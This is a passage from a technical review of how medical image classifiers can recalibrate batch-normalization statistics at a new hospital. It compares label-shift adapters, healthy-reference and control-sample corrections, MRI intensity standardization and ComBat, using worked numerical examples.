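Park and colleagues' label shift adapter adjusts a model to the target's estimated class shares instead of assuming that the classes are balanced. Before releasing the model, the developer uses labelled source data to train a small additional network, which takes a description of the class imbalance and outputs changes to the final features and the classifier's weights. During training, the developer simulates the source's own class mix, a balanced mix and the reverse of the source's mix. At the target, the adapter estimates the class shares as a running average of the model's predictions.

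Hybrid-TTN also uses predicted class shares, but only to choose which channels keep their source statistics. The method a hospital combines with the adapter determines which statistics are used, and this choice matters a great deal. Park and colleagues tried two combinations on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with the source's class mix reversed. The frozen network scored 33.9% on these images.

| Normalization method | Without adapter | With adapter |
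|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics with entropy minimization | 20.3% | 30.3% |
| Instance-aware layer | 49.7% | 71.6% |

With batch statistics, the adapter recovered 10 points, but the network still scored below the frozen one. This suggests that changing the end of a network cannot fully correct the errors that unsuitable statistics cause in earlier layers. Entropy minimization may also have contributed to the drop.

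Knowing the true class shares would have raised accuracy only slightly here, from 71.6% to 72.9%, but from 63.3% to 69.6% on a balanced test set. The adapter's predictions were therefore a less reliable guide to the class mix on the balanced set, even though that case seems easier.

Simpler prior correction did not work as well. Park and colleagues combined it with the instance-aware layer and entropy minimization, and the combination scored 39.7% on the reversed mix, 10 points lower than the layer alone. This may be because entropy minimization distorted the predictions used to estimate the class shares.

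### Tests on medical images

*Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained to grade liver scarring and COVID-19 severity from CT scans. Each network has several classifiers, trained as if a different grade were the most common for each one. At a new hospital, the method combines the classifiers without explicitly estimating prevalence. It chooses the combination that gives the most similar predictions for two altered copies of the same scan, such as one rotated and one with added noise.

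| Test set | Patients | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, TENT | Accuracy, combined classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver scarring, centre A | 99 | 52.5% | 53.2% | 61.0% |
| Liver scarring, centre B | 50 | 40.7% | 42.7% | 50.7% |
| COVID-19 severity | 370 | 36.2% | 36.4% | 40.2% |

The AUC also rose by 2.7 to 4.6 points. The gains are consistent, although 10 points at centre B represents only five patients. Like the prevalence estimators, the method assumes that scans of the same grade look the same everywhere.

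To support this assumption, Ma and colleagues note that an automatic tool outlined the liver equally well at all the centres. However, outlining a liver is much easier than grading its scarring, so the scanner could still have affected the grades. Their stronger evidence is that performance at centre A improved when they made the mix of grades in the training data more like centre A's. This shows that the case mix mattered, but not that it was the only difference.

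*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* covered many more tasks, training networks on 30 medical classification tasks and testing them on held-out images with up to ten times as many images in the most common class as in the rarest. It adjusted each network's scores with a scale and an offset, fitted to labelled development images reweighted to match the target's prevalence. The study calls this re-calibration, but it does not change the normalization statistics. On the 24 two-class tasks, the adjustment lowered the error rate by an average of 25% relative to the unadjusted networks.

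Rescaling the scores alone was not enough, because a change in prevalence also shifts them towards one class. The adjustment still worked when the prevalence estimate was slightly wrong. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over to data with a different prevalence. This is worrying because only one of 53 papers using the same datasets mentioned adjusting the probabilities.

These tests satisfy the label-shift assumption by construction, because the development and test images for each task come from the same dataset and the study explicitly sets aside changes in acquisition. The study therefore provides strong evidence about prevalence but little about a new hospital with a different scanner. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, reports that prevalence can be estimated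 accurately from the data across 30 tasks. This paper, too, is about prevalence shift, so we should not expect the same accuracy when the scanner also changes.

The workflow also allows a hospital to take its prevalence from medical records or epidemiological studies. This would avoid the circularity, because neither depends on the scanner. The estimate does not have to be exact. Suppose records suggest that 10% of patients are ill when the true figure is 5%, and the hospital reweights the source data to 10% prevalence before correcting the mean and standard deviation. In the one-channel example with no scanner change, specificity would be 94%, compared with 58% after plain recalibration.

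The records must describe the patients whose scans supply the statistics, since a hospital-wide prevalence figure could be badly wrong for a surgical ward. They also need to include severity and lesion burden if these differ from the source.

### Errors that a new threshold can repair

If recalibration shifts and stretches every score in the same way, moving the threshold can fully correct the error. A hospital with some labelled scans could use them to set the new threshold. Roschewitz and colleagues describe doing this with historical data from a new site, which assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

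Prior correction alone would not move the threshold enough, because it accounts for the change in prevalence but not for the shift that recalibration causes. In the one-channel example with 5% prevalence, prior correction with the true prevalence raises the recalibrated threshold only from −1.8 to −1.36. Specificity rises from 58% to 74%, still far below the frozen model's 97.7%.

Comparing AUC with balanced accuracy can show whether the threshold is the main problem. In the frozen networks that Nielen and colleagues tested on Camelyon17, the average AUC was 97.0% but balanced accuracy was only 87.4%. The scores ranked most patches correctly, so better thresholds would probably have recovered some of the lost accuracy. On mammograms, the AUC was 61.3% and balanced accuracy was 59.4%. No threshold could have helped much, because the scores barely distinguished normal images from abnormal ones.

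In *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification*, Tachibana, Nagasaka and colleagues (2025) also found that feature quality mattered more than the change in class shares. They trained networks on 16 types of cell from colorectal cancer tissue, with class shares that differed from the true ones by factors of up to 20. In their statistical model, raising a cell type's separability score from 0.3 to 0.5 was associated with an F1 score about 0.33 higher, while the full range of class-share differences accounted for less than 0.08.

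Correcting the output cannot restore a lesion signal that an earlier layer has removed. In the lesion example, recalibrating on a batch with a 20% lesion share put every lesion below the next layer's cut-off, and many networks set such values to zero. If no other channel carried the signal, scans with and without a tumour would then produce the same final score, so no threshold could separate them. To recover the signal, the hospital would have to correct the mean and standard deviation in the layer where it disappeared.

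## Using healthy reference patients or healthy tissue

A hospital can separate its scanner's effect on batch-normalization statistics from its patients' effect if it knows how much disease some of its scans contain. The simplest case is a set of scans from healthy patients, where prevalence is 0. If these patients resemble the healthy patients at the source hospital, any difference between the two groups' statistics comes from the scanner.

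### Measuring the scanner on healthy scans

Suppose a channel's values in healthy source patients have mean m0 and standard deviation s, and the new scanner turns every value x into ax + b. Healthy patients at the target then have mean mH = am0 + b and standard deviation sH = as. Solving for the scanner gives

a = sH/s and b = mH − am0

The same scanner would have changed the stored source mean μ and standard deviation σ to aμ + b and aσ, so the layer should use these values. The gain a and offset b then cancel, and each target patient gets the value that the network would have computed on the source's scanner, regardless of the target's prevalence.

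In the two-hospital example, healthy source patients have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. Healthy patients at Hospital B have a mean of −3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.70, so a = 0.70 and b = −3.0 + 1.4 = −1.6. The stored mean moves from 0 to −1.6 and the stored standard deviation from 2.24 to 1.56. At Hospital A, healthy patients have the same statistics as at the source, so a = 1, b = 0 and the model does not change.

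In a network with many layers, the procedure would be:

1. Before release, the developer runs healthy source images through the trained network and saves each channel's mean and standard deviation alongside the ordinary stored statistics.
2. The hospital runs its healthy scans as far as the first batch-normalization layer, calculates a and b for each channel, and replaces μ and σ with aμ + b and aσ.
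3. It passes the corrected values on and repeats step 2 at the next layer.

The developer has to do the first step, because the ordinary stored statistics mix healthy and ill patients.

Skipping the calculation and putting the healthy patients' own mean and standard deviation into the network would repeat the error of the all-healthy batch, where half the healthy patients get a false alarm. The table compares the options at a hospital with Hospital B's scanner and Hospital A's 10% prevalence.

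| Statistics in the layer | Mean | Standard deviation | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (frozen model) | 0 | 2.24 | >99.9% | 39% |
| All target patients | −2.72 | 1.09 | 65.5% | >99.9% |
| Healthy target patients only | −3.00 | 0.70 | 50.0% | >99.9% |
| Source, carried over with a and b | −1.60 | 1.56 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

A modest number of healthy patients would be enough in this example. With 20, the typical error in the threshold is about 0.39 within-group standard deviations, which would lower either sensitivity or specificity to about 95%. With 100, it is 0.17. Adding patients would help more than adding slices from the same patient, because those slices share the same anatomy.

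### Healthy tissue in brain MRI

Brain MRI researchers have long used a similar idea, usually with healthy tissue instead of healthy people. MRI brightness has no standard units, so the same brain can look brighter on one scanner than on another. A correction called WhiteStripe finds white matter that looks normal and expresses all other brightness values as a number of standard deviations above or below it. *Standardization of brain MR images across machines and protocols* compares it with other methods, including the z-score, which uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole brain. A tumour that fills 5% of the brain and is five standard deviations brighter than the rest raises the whole-brain standard deviation by 48%, but doesn't change the statistics of normal white matter.

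WhiteStripe uses the healthy tissue's statistics directly. This is safe if the developer prepares the training images the same way, because the network then learns from values centred on normal white matter.

The choice of reference tissue depends on the disease. *Voxel-Based MRI Intensitometry Reveals Extent of Cerebral White Matter Pathology* studies amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which damages particular nerve tracts, so it excludes those tracts and sets the brightness scale from the remaining white matter. *White matter hyperintensity quantification in large-scale clinical acute ischemic stroke cohorts* studies stroke patients, whose white matter often contains bright lesions. It estimates normal white matter from the peak of the brightness distribution, which scattered lesions barely move, and scales each scan to put that peak at 0.75. A single reference value can correct a gain,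 but not both a gain and an offset.

Two tissues can determine both the offset and the scale of the intensities. *Abnormalities in normal-appearing white matter from which multiple sclerosis lesions arise* used one healthy person as the reference for each of 110 scanners. It set that person's median grey-matter value to 0 and median white-matter value to 1, then applied the same scale to every later patient on that scanner. This is practical, but any peculiarity of the reference person affects all of those patients. A patient's own tissue can also be a poor reference because, as the paper's subject suggests, white matter that looks normal may already be abnormal where a lesion will later form.

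RAVEL goes further by estimating several kinds of scanner variation at once. *Harmonization of Brain Diffusion MRI* explains that it models the brightness at each point in the brain as the sum of an average, known clinical effects, unknown scanner effects and a residual. RAVEL estimates the scanner effects from the fluid around the brain, assuming that disease does not change the fluid's brightness, and then removes them everywhere else. On scans from more than 900 people in an Alzheimer's study, the average brightness of the hippocampus distinguished mild cognitive impairment from healthy ageing with an AUC of 67% after RAVEL and 59% after WhiteStripe. Both figures are low, but RAVEL kept at least as much of the disease signal while removing more scanner variation.

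If disease reaches the reference region, the correction also removes part of the disease signal. *TRAECR*, a tool that applies RAVEL to PET scans, warns users about this and recommends first checking that the region is stable across patients and groups.

### ComBat when site and diagnosis coincide

ComBat corrects measurements taken from scans, such as the thickness of the cortex, instead of the images themselves. *Empirical assessment of the assumptions of ComBat with diffusion tensor imaging* gives its model for a measurement y, which for a single covariate is

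y = α + βx + γ + δε

Here α is the overall average, x is a covariate such as diagnosis, and β is its effect. Each site has its own offset γ and noise scale δ, and ε is random noise. ComBat subtracts γ and divides the remaining noise by δ, but leaves βx in place. If diagnosis is a covariate, a hospital with more ill patients keeps its different average. Without that covariate, ComBat removes the difference as if it were a scanner effect, much as recalibration does.

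This works only if each site has both healthy and ill people. Suppose two sites each have 100 people and identical scanners, and the means of the healthy and ill groups are four standard deviations apart. The table shows how precisely a model that includes diagnosis can estimate the difference in scanner offset, and how much one that omits diagnosis would wrongly remove. Both are in within-group standard deviations.

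| Share of people ill at the two sites | Standard error, with diagnosis | Disease signal removed, without diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.14 | 0 |
| 5% and 95% | 0.32 | 3.6 |
| 1% and 99% | 0.71 | 3.9 |
| 0% and 100% | cannot be estimated | 4.0 |

At 1% and 99%, the estimate depends almost entirely on one ill person at the first site and one healthy person at the second. In the last row, everyone at one site is healthy and everyone at the other is ill, so the data determine only the sum of β and the scanner difference, and any split between the two fits equally well. ComBat requires the site offsets to average zero, but this only fixes the overall zero point and cannot separate site from diagnosis. ComBat also pools information across measurements, which reduces noise but doesn't make up for the lack of ill and healthy people at the same site to compare.

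Multi-site studies commonly include diagnosis as a covariate in ComBat. *Conservation of structural brain connectivity in people with multiple sclerosis* includes it with age and sex across seven centres, and *Assessing Multi-Site rs-fMRI-Based Connectomic Harmonization Using Information Theory* protects the same three covariates. But a yes-or-no diagnosis does not capture severity. If one site's patients have more advanced disease, ComBat can attribute part of the resulting difference to the scanner. The multiple sclerosis researchers used diagnosis as a stand-in for disability and cognitive scores because they had no such scores for healthy people. In its comparisons, *DeepResBat* gives ComBat a cognitive test score as well as the diagnosis, which should capture some of the difference in severity.

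The model also assumes that disease adds the same β at every hospital. This is false at Hospital B, where the scanner's gain of 0.70 shrinks the gap between healthy and ill patients from 4 to 2.8.

A hospital with unlabelled scans cannot include every patient's diagnosis in ComBat. It could instead fit γ and δ on healthy people only and apply them to everyone, which makes ComBat a version of the healthy-reference method. This does not solve the extreme cases in the table, because a site with five healthy people has only those five to compare with the other site.

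### Untreated cells in microscopy

Biologists who photograph cells can use untreated cells as a healthy reference. They grow cells in wells on a plate, add a drug or switch off a gene in most wells, and leave the others untreated as negative controls. Plates made on different days look different even when the cells received the same treatment. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025) compares two ways to correct for this. Normalizing on the whole plate is simple but can hide biological signal if most of the wells look alike. Normalizing on the controls avoids this problem but needs enough control wells for a stable estimate.

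The closest existing work to a healthy reference for batch normalization is *Closing the Domain Gap in Biomedical Imaging by In-Context Control Samples*, in which Sanchez-Fernandez, Pinetz and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognize how a drug acts on cells. They model a channel's mean for an image as a technical offset, shared by the whole experiment, plus an offset for the type of drug, which is zero for controls.

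The network performed poorly when its statistics were recomputed from controls alone at test time. It performed better when control statistics were also used during training. The derivation above predicts this, because a network trained with statistics from patients and controls together has thresholds that are wrong for control-only statistics.

Their own method, CS-ARM-BN, calculates the statistics from controls and treated cells together, both in training and in use. The controls reduce the effect of a changed case mix but do not remove it. In the medical example, adding 100 healthy controls to each group of 100 patients would lower the prevalences from 50% and 10% to 25% and 5%, and the difference between the two batch means would fall from 1.6 to 0.8.

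An ordinary ResNet's accuracy fell from 93.9% on familiar experiments to 86.2% on new ones, while networks trained with each experiment's own statistics already reached 93.5% on new ones. Sanchez-Fernandez and colleagues found controls most useful when a new experiment was small, had a different mix of drugs or came from another laboratory. The earlier *Incorporating knowledge of plates in batch normalization improves generalization of deep learning* (Lin and Lu, 2022) also drew each training batch from a single experiment, so that the layer's statistics reflected technical effects the images shared.

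Healthy patients are harder to standardize than control wells, which contain the same type of cell in every experiment. Two hospitals' healthy patients may differ in age, weight and other illnesses.

### Phantoms, travelling patients and other organs

A phantom is an object with known properties that a hospital scans to check its equipment. It has no disease, so case mix cannot affect the result. *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* (2023) uses this approach to calibrate scanner colours for prostate biopsies from four sites. A phantom is better for correcting images before they enter the network than for computing statistics inside the network, because it looks nothing like the tissue the deeper channels learned to recognize. Colour calibration also cannot correct differences in how laboratories stain their slides.

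Hospitals can also make the scans more alike in the first place. *Making Radiomics More Reproducible across Scanner and Imaging Protocol Variations* (Mali, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) describes a European programme that standardizes PET scans and a US health system that cut its MRI protocols from 168 to 66, but notes that MRI lacks comparable guidelines.

Scanning the same people at both hospitals gives a more direct measurement. The case mix is then identical even if some of the people are ill, as long as their disease does not change between scans. Comparing each person's two values largely cancels out differences between people. *The Reproducibility of Cerebrovascular Reactivity Across MRI Scanners* reports on 20 people scanned at two sites to measure how blood vessels in the brain respond to carbon dioxide. The differences between sites were minimal, so there was little for a correction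 to remove. Two separate groups of patients could have produced different averages on the same two scanners.

Pathologists can scan the same glass slide on different machines, so patients don't need to travel. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) used 48 slides, each scanned on five machines. Its method, SlideRuler, uses nine regions of a slide to predict how the scanner changed a large pretrained network's features for a tenth region. This reduced the average distance between the features of the same tissue on different scanners by 16% to 39%. Using regions from the same slide, instead of other slides on the same scanner, accounted for only 6% to 9% of that reduction. Most of the correction was therefore shared across slides from the same scanner, which suggests a hospital could measure it once and apply it to many patients. The study did not test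 whether diagnoses improved.

Slides of another organ from the same laboratory can reveal a difference in staining, which rescanning a finished slide cannot. In *Multi-site cross-organ calibrated deep learning (MuSClD)*, Zhou, Koyuncu and colleagues (2023) trained a skin cancer classifier on 85 Australian patients and tested it on 352 Swiss ones. Before training, they used an image-translation network, guided by Swiss lung slides, to make the Australian skin slides look as though the Swiss laboratory had prepared them.

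Invasive squamous cell carcinoma made up 12% of the Australian group and 57% of the Swiss group. Matching the skin slides directly could have mixed this difference into the correction, but the lung slides contained no information about it. The AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.92 for invasive squamous cell carcinoma and from 0.87 to 0.92 for basal cell carcinoma. This is good evidence that slides of an unrelated organ can capture the effects of a laboratory's staining and scanning. However, the method retrains the classifier, so the result does not show how well lung slides would correct batch-normalization statistics.

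### Batches matched to the training case mix

If a hospital can identify ill patients as well as healthy ones, it can recalibrate on a batch with the same case mix as the training data. With Hospital B's scanner, a batch of half healthy and half ill patients gives the right statistics, whatever the hospital's own prevalence. The developer does not need to supply separate statistics for healthy patients. The batch also contains real disease, so its statistics reflect how the scanner changes the appearance of lesions.

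The match has to be by image and pixel, because batch normalization averages over these rather than over patients. For the fatty liver network, the share to match is the 84% of training images that showed the disease, not the share of patients who had it. For tumours, the lesions should also fill about the same share of the image as in training. Finding enough ill patients may take time. At a clinic with 5% prevalence, a balanced batch of 100 would require the records of about 1,000 people. The hospital could use fewer ill patients and give each more weight, but the estimate would then depend heavily on those few.

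Some cell experiments have matched batches by design. In *RxRx1* (Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues, 2023), each of 51 experiments contains nearly the same set of 1,138 genetic treatments. Using each experiment's own normalization statistics in both training and testing raised accuracy on new experiments from 75.1% to 87.1%. Like the balanced tumour patches, this result shows how well recalibration can work when the case mix stays the same.

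Hospitals already collect special calibration sets for purposes other than computing normalization statistics. *Augmenting the Pathology Lab* (2019) describes fine-tuning one network of a skin pathology system at each of three new laboratories, using about 500 consecutive slides plus 20 extra melanomas. The extra melanomas give the network more examples of an important disease. But a laboratory that also computed normalization statistics from this set would need to weight the slides to match the original training data.

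Where no one has labelled the scans, a more robust model might substitute for a pathologist. Gao and colleagues adjust a small network on a new scanner by adding one constant to its scores, chosen so that its predictions agree as closely as possible with those of a large model. About 150 unlabelled cells from five images are enough for this adjustment, which moves the threshold without changing the normalization statistics. A large model could also help choose cells for a matched batch, but if the scanner biased the model's predictions, the batch would have the wrong case mix.

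### Where a healthy reference can fail

Someone has to decide which scans are healthy, and a few mistakes can matter. Suppose the scanner is unchanged, but 5% of the supposedly healthy patients are ill. They move the mean only from −2 to −1.8 but raise the standard deviation from 1 to 1.33. The estimated gain is therefore 1.33 instead of 1, which moves the threshold from 0 to 0.85 and lowers sensitivity from 97.7% to 87%. Calculating a and b from the median and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) would keep sensitivity at about 96%.

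A 5% error rate is realistic if software chooses the reference tissue. Hou and Huang trained a classifier to find benign glands in prostate biopsies, and 24 of the 327 regions it selected (7%) were tumour. Some slides also contain too little benign tissue. Even when the researchers sampled 2,048 regions per scan, only 58 of 105 scans had at least 16 regions of benign gland and 16 of supporting tissue.

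Healthy people also differ between hospitals. If healthy patients at the target hospital are older and their age raises their values by 0.5, the method corrects for the difference as if it were a scanner offset and raises the threshold by 0.5. This keeps specificity at 97.7%. The correction is useful if age raises ill patients' values by the same amount, because sensitivity also stays at 97.7%, but sensitivity falls to 93% if age does not affect their values. Matching the healthy groups by age and sex would reduce the problem, but hospitals may also differ in unrecorded ways.

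A scanner may change lesions differently from healthy tissue. For example, it might compress very bright values, and the correction would then place ill patients around +1 instead of +2. Sensitivity would fall to 84%, and the cause would not be visible in healthy scans. Hou and Huang learned how a shift in healthy tissue relates to a shift in lesions, instead of subtracting the same shift from both. In simulations where lesions and healthy tissue responded very differently, this reduced the average error from 3.77 to 1.66. Learning that relationship requires lesions scanned on both machines.

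Channels that respond only inside lesions are especially difficult, because healthy tissue produces only noise in them. If a new scanner doubles the noise in the earlier lesion channel but leaves lesions unchanged, the method calculates a gain of 2 and doubles the stored standard deviation. Lesions then fall from 6.9 standard deviations above the mean to 3.4, which is the next layer's cut-off, so the network misses about half of the lesion positions, while the frozen model would have found nearly all of them. Comparing two healthy tissues with different average values, as the multiple sclerosis study did with grey and white matter, avoids confusing noise with gain, but it helps only in channels where those tissues differ.

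In deeper layers, a new scanner can also change healthy and lesion signals by different amounts, because each channel combines several earlier ones. Suppose a channel adds an edge signal to a texture signal, and the new scanner doubles only the edge signal. If healthy tissue produces mostly edges and lesions produce mostly texture, the channel's gain will be about 2 for healthy tissue and about 1 for lesions. A correction estimated from healthy scans would then roughly halve the lesion signal. Many networks also set negative values to zero between layers, so a change that starts as a gain and offset may not remain one in later layers.

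Correcting the layers in order should help, because the deeper ones should then need a gain close to 1 and an offset close to 0. If the deeper layers still need a large correction, the scanner's effect may be more complicated or the healthy patients may be different. Eastwood and colleagues suggest a more direct check for artificial data, in which they produce source and target versions of the same image and measure how far apart their features remain after adaptation. A hospital could do the same with patients scanned on both machines.

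No published study seems to have used healthy scans to carry over stored batch-normalization statistics in a network for clinical images. The fatty liver data would allow a small first test. About 17 of the 55 patients at the second hospital had healthy livers, so researchers could calculate a and b from some of them and measure sensitivity and specificity on the rest of the 55. The test would be demanding because the two hospitals' healthy groups may differ in more than the scanner. All 55 patients had obesity, and the source's healthy patients came from a transplantation centre.
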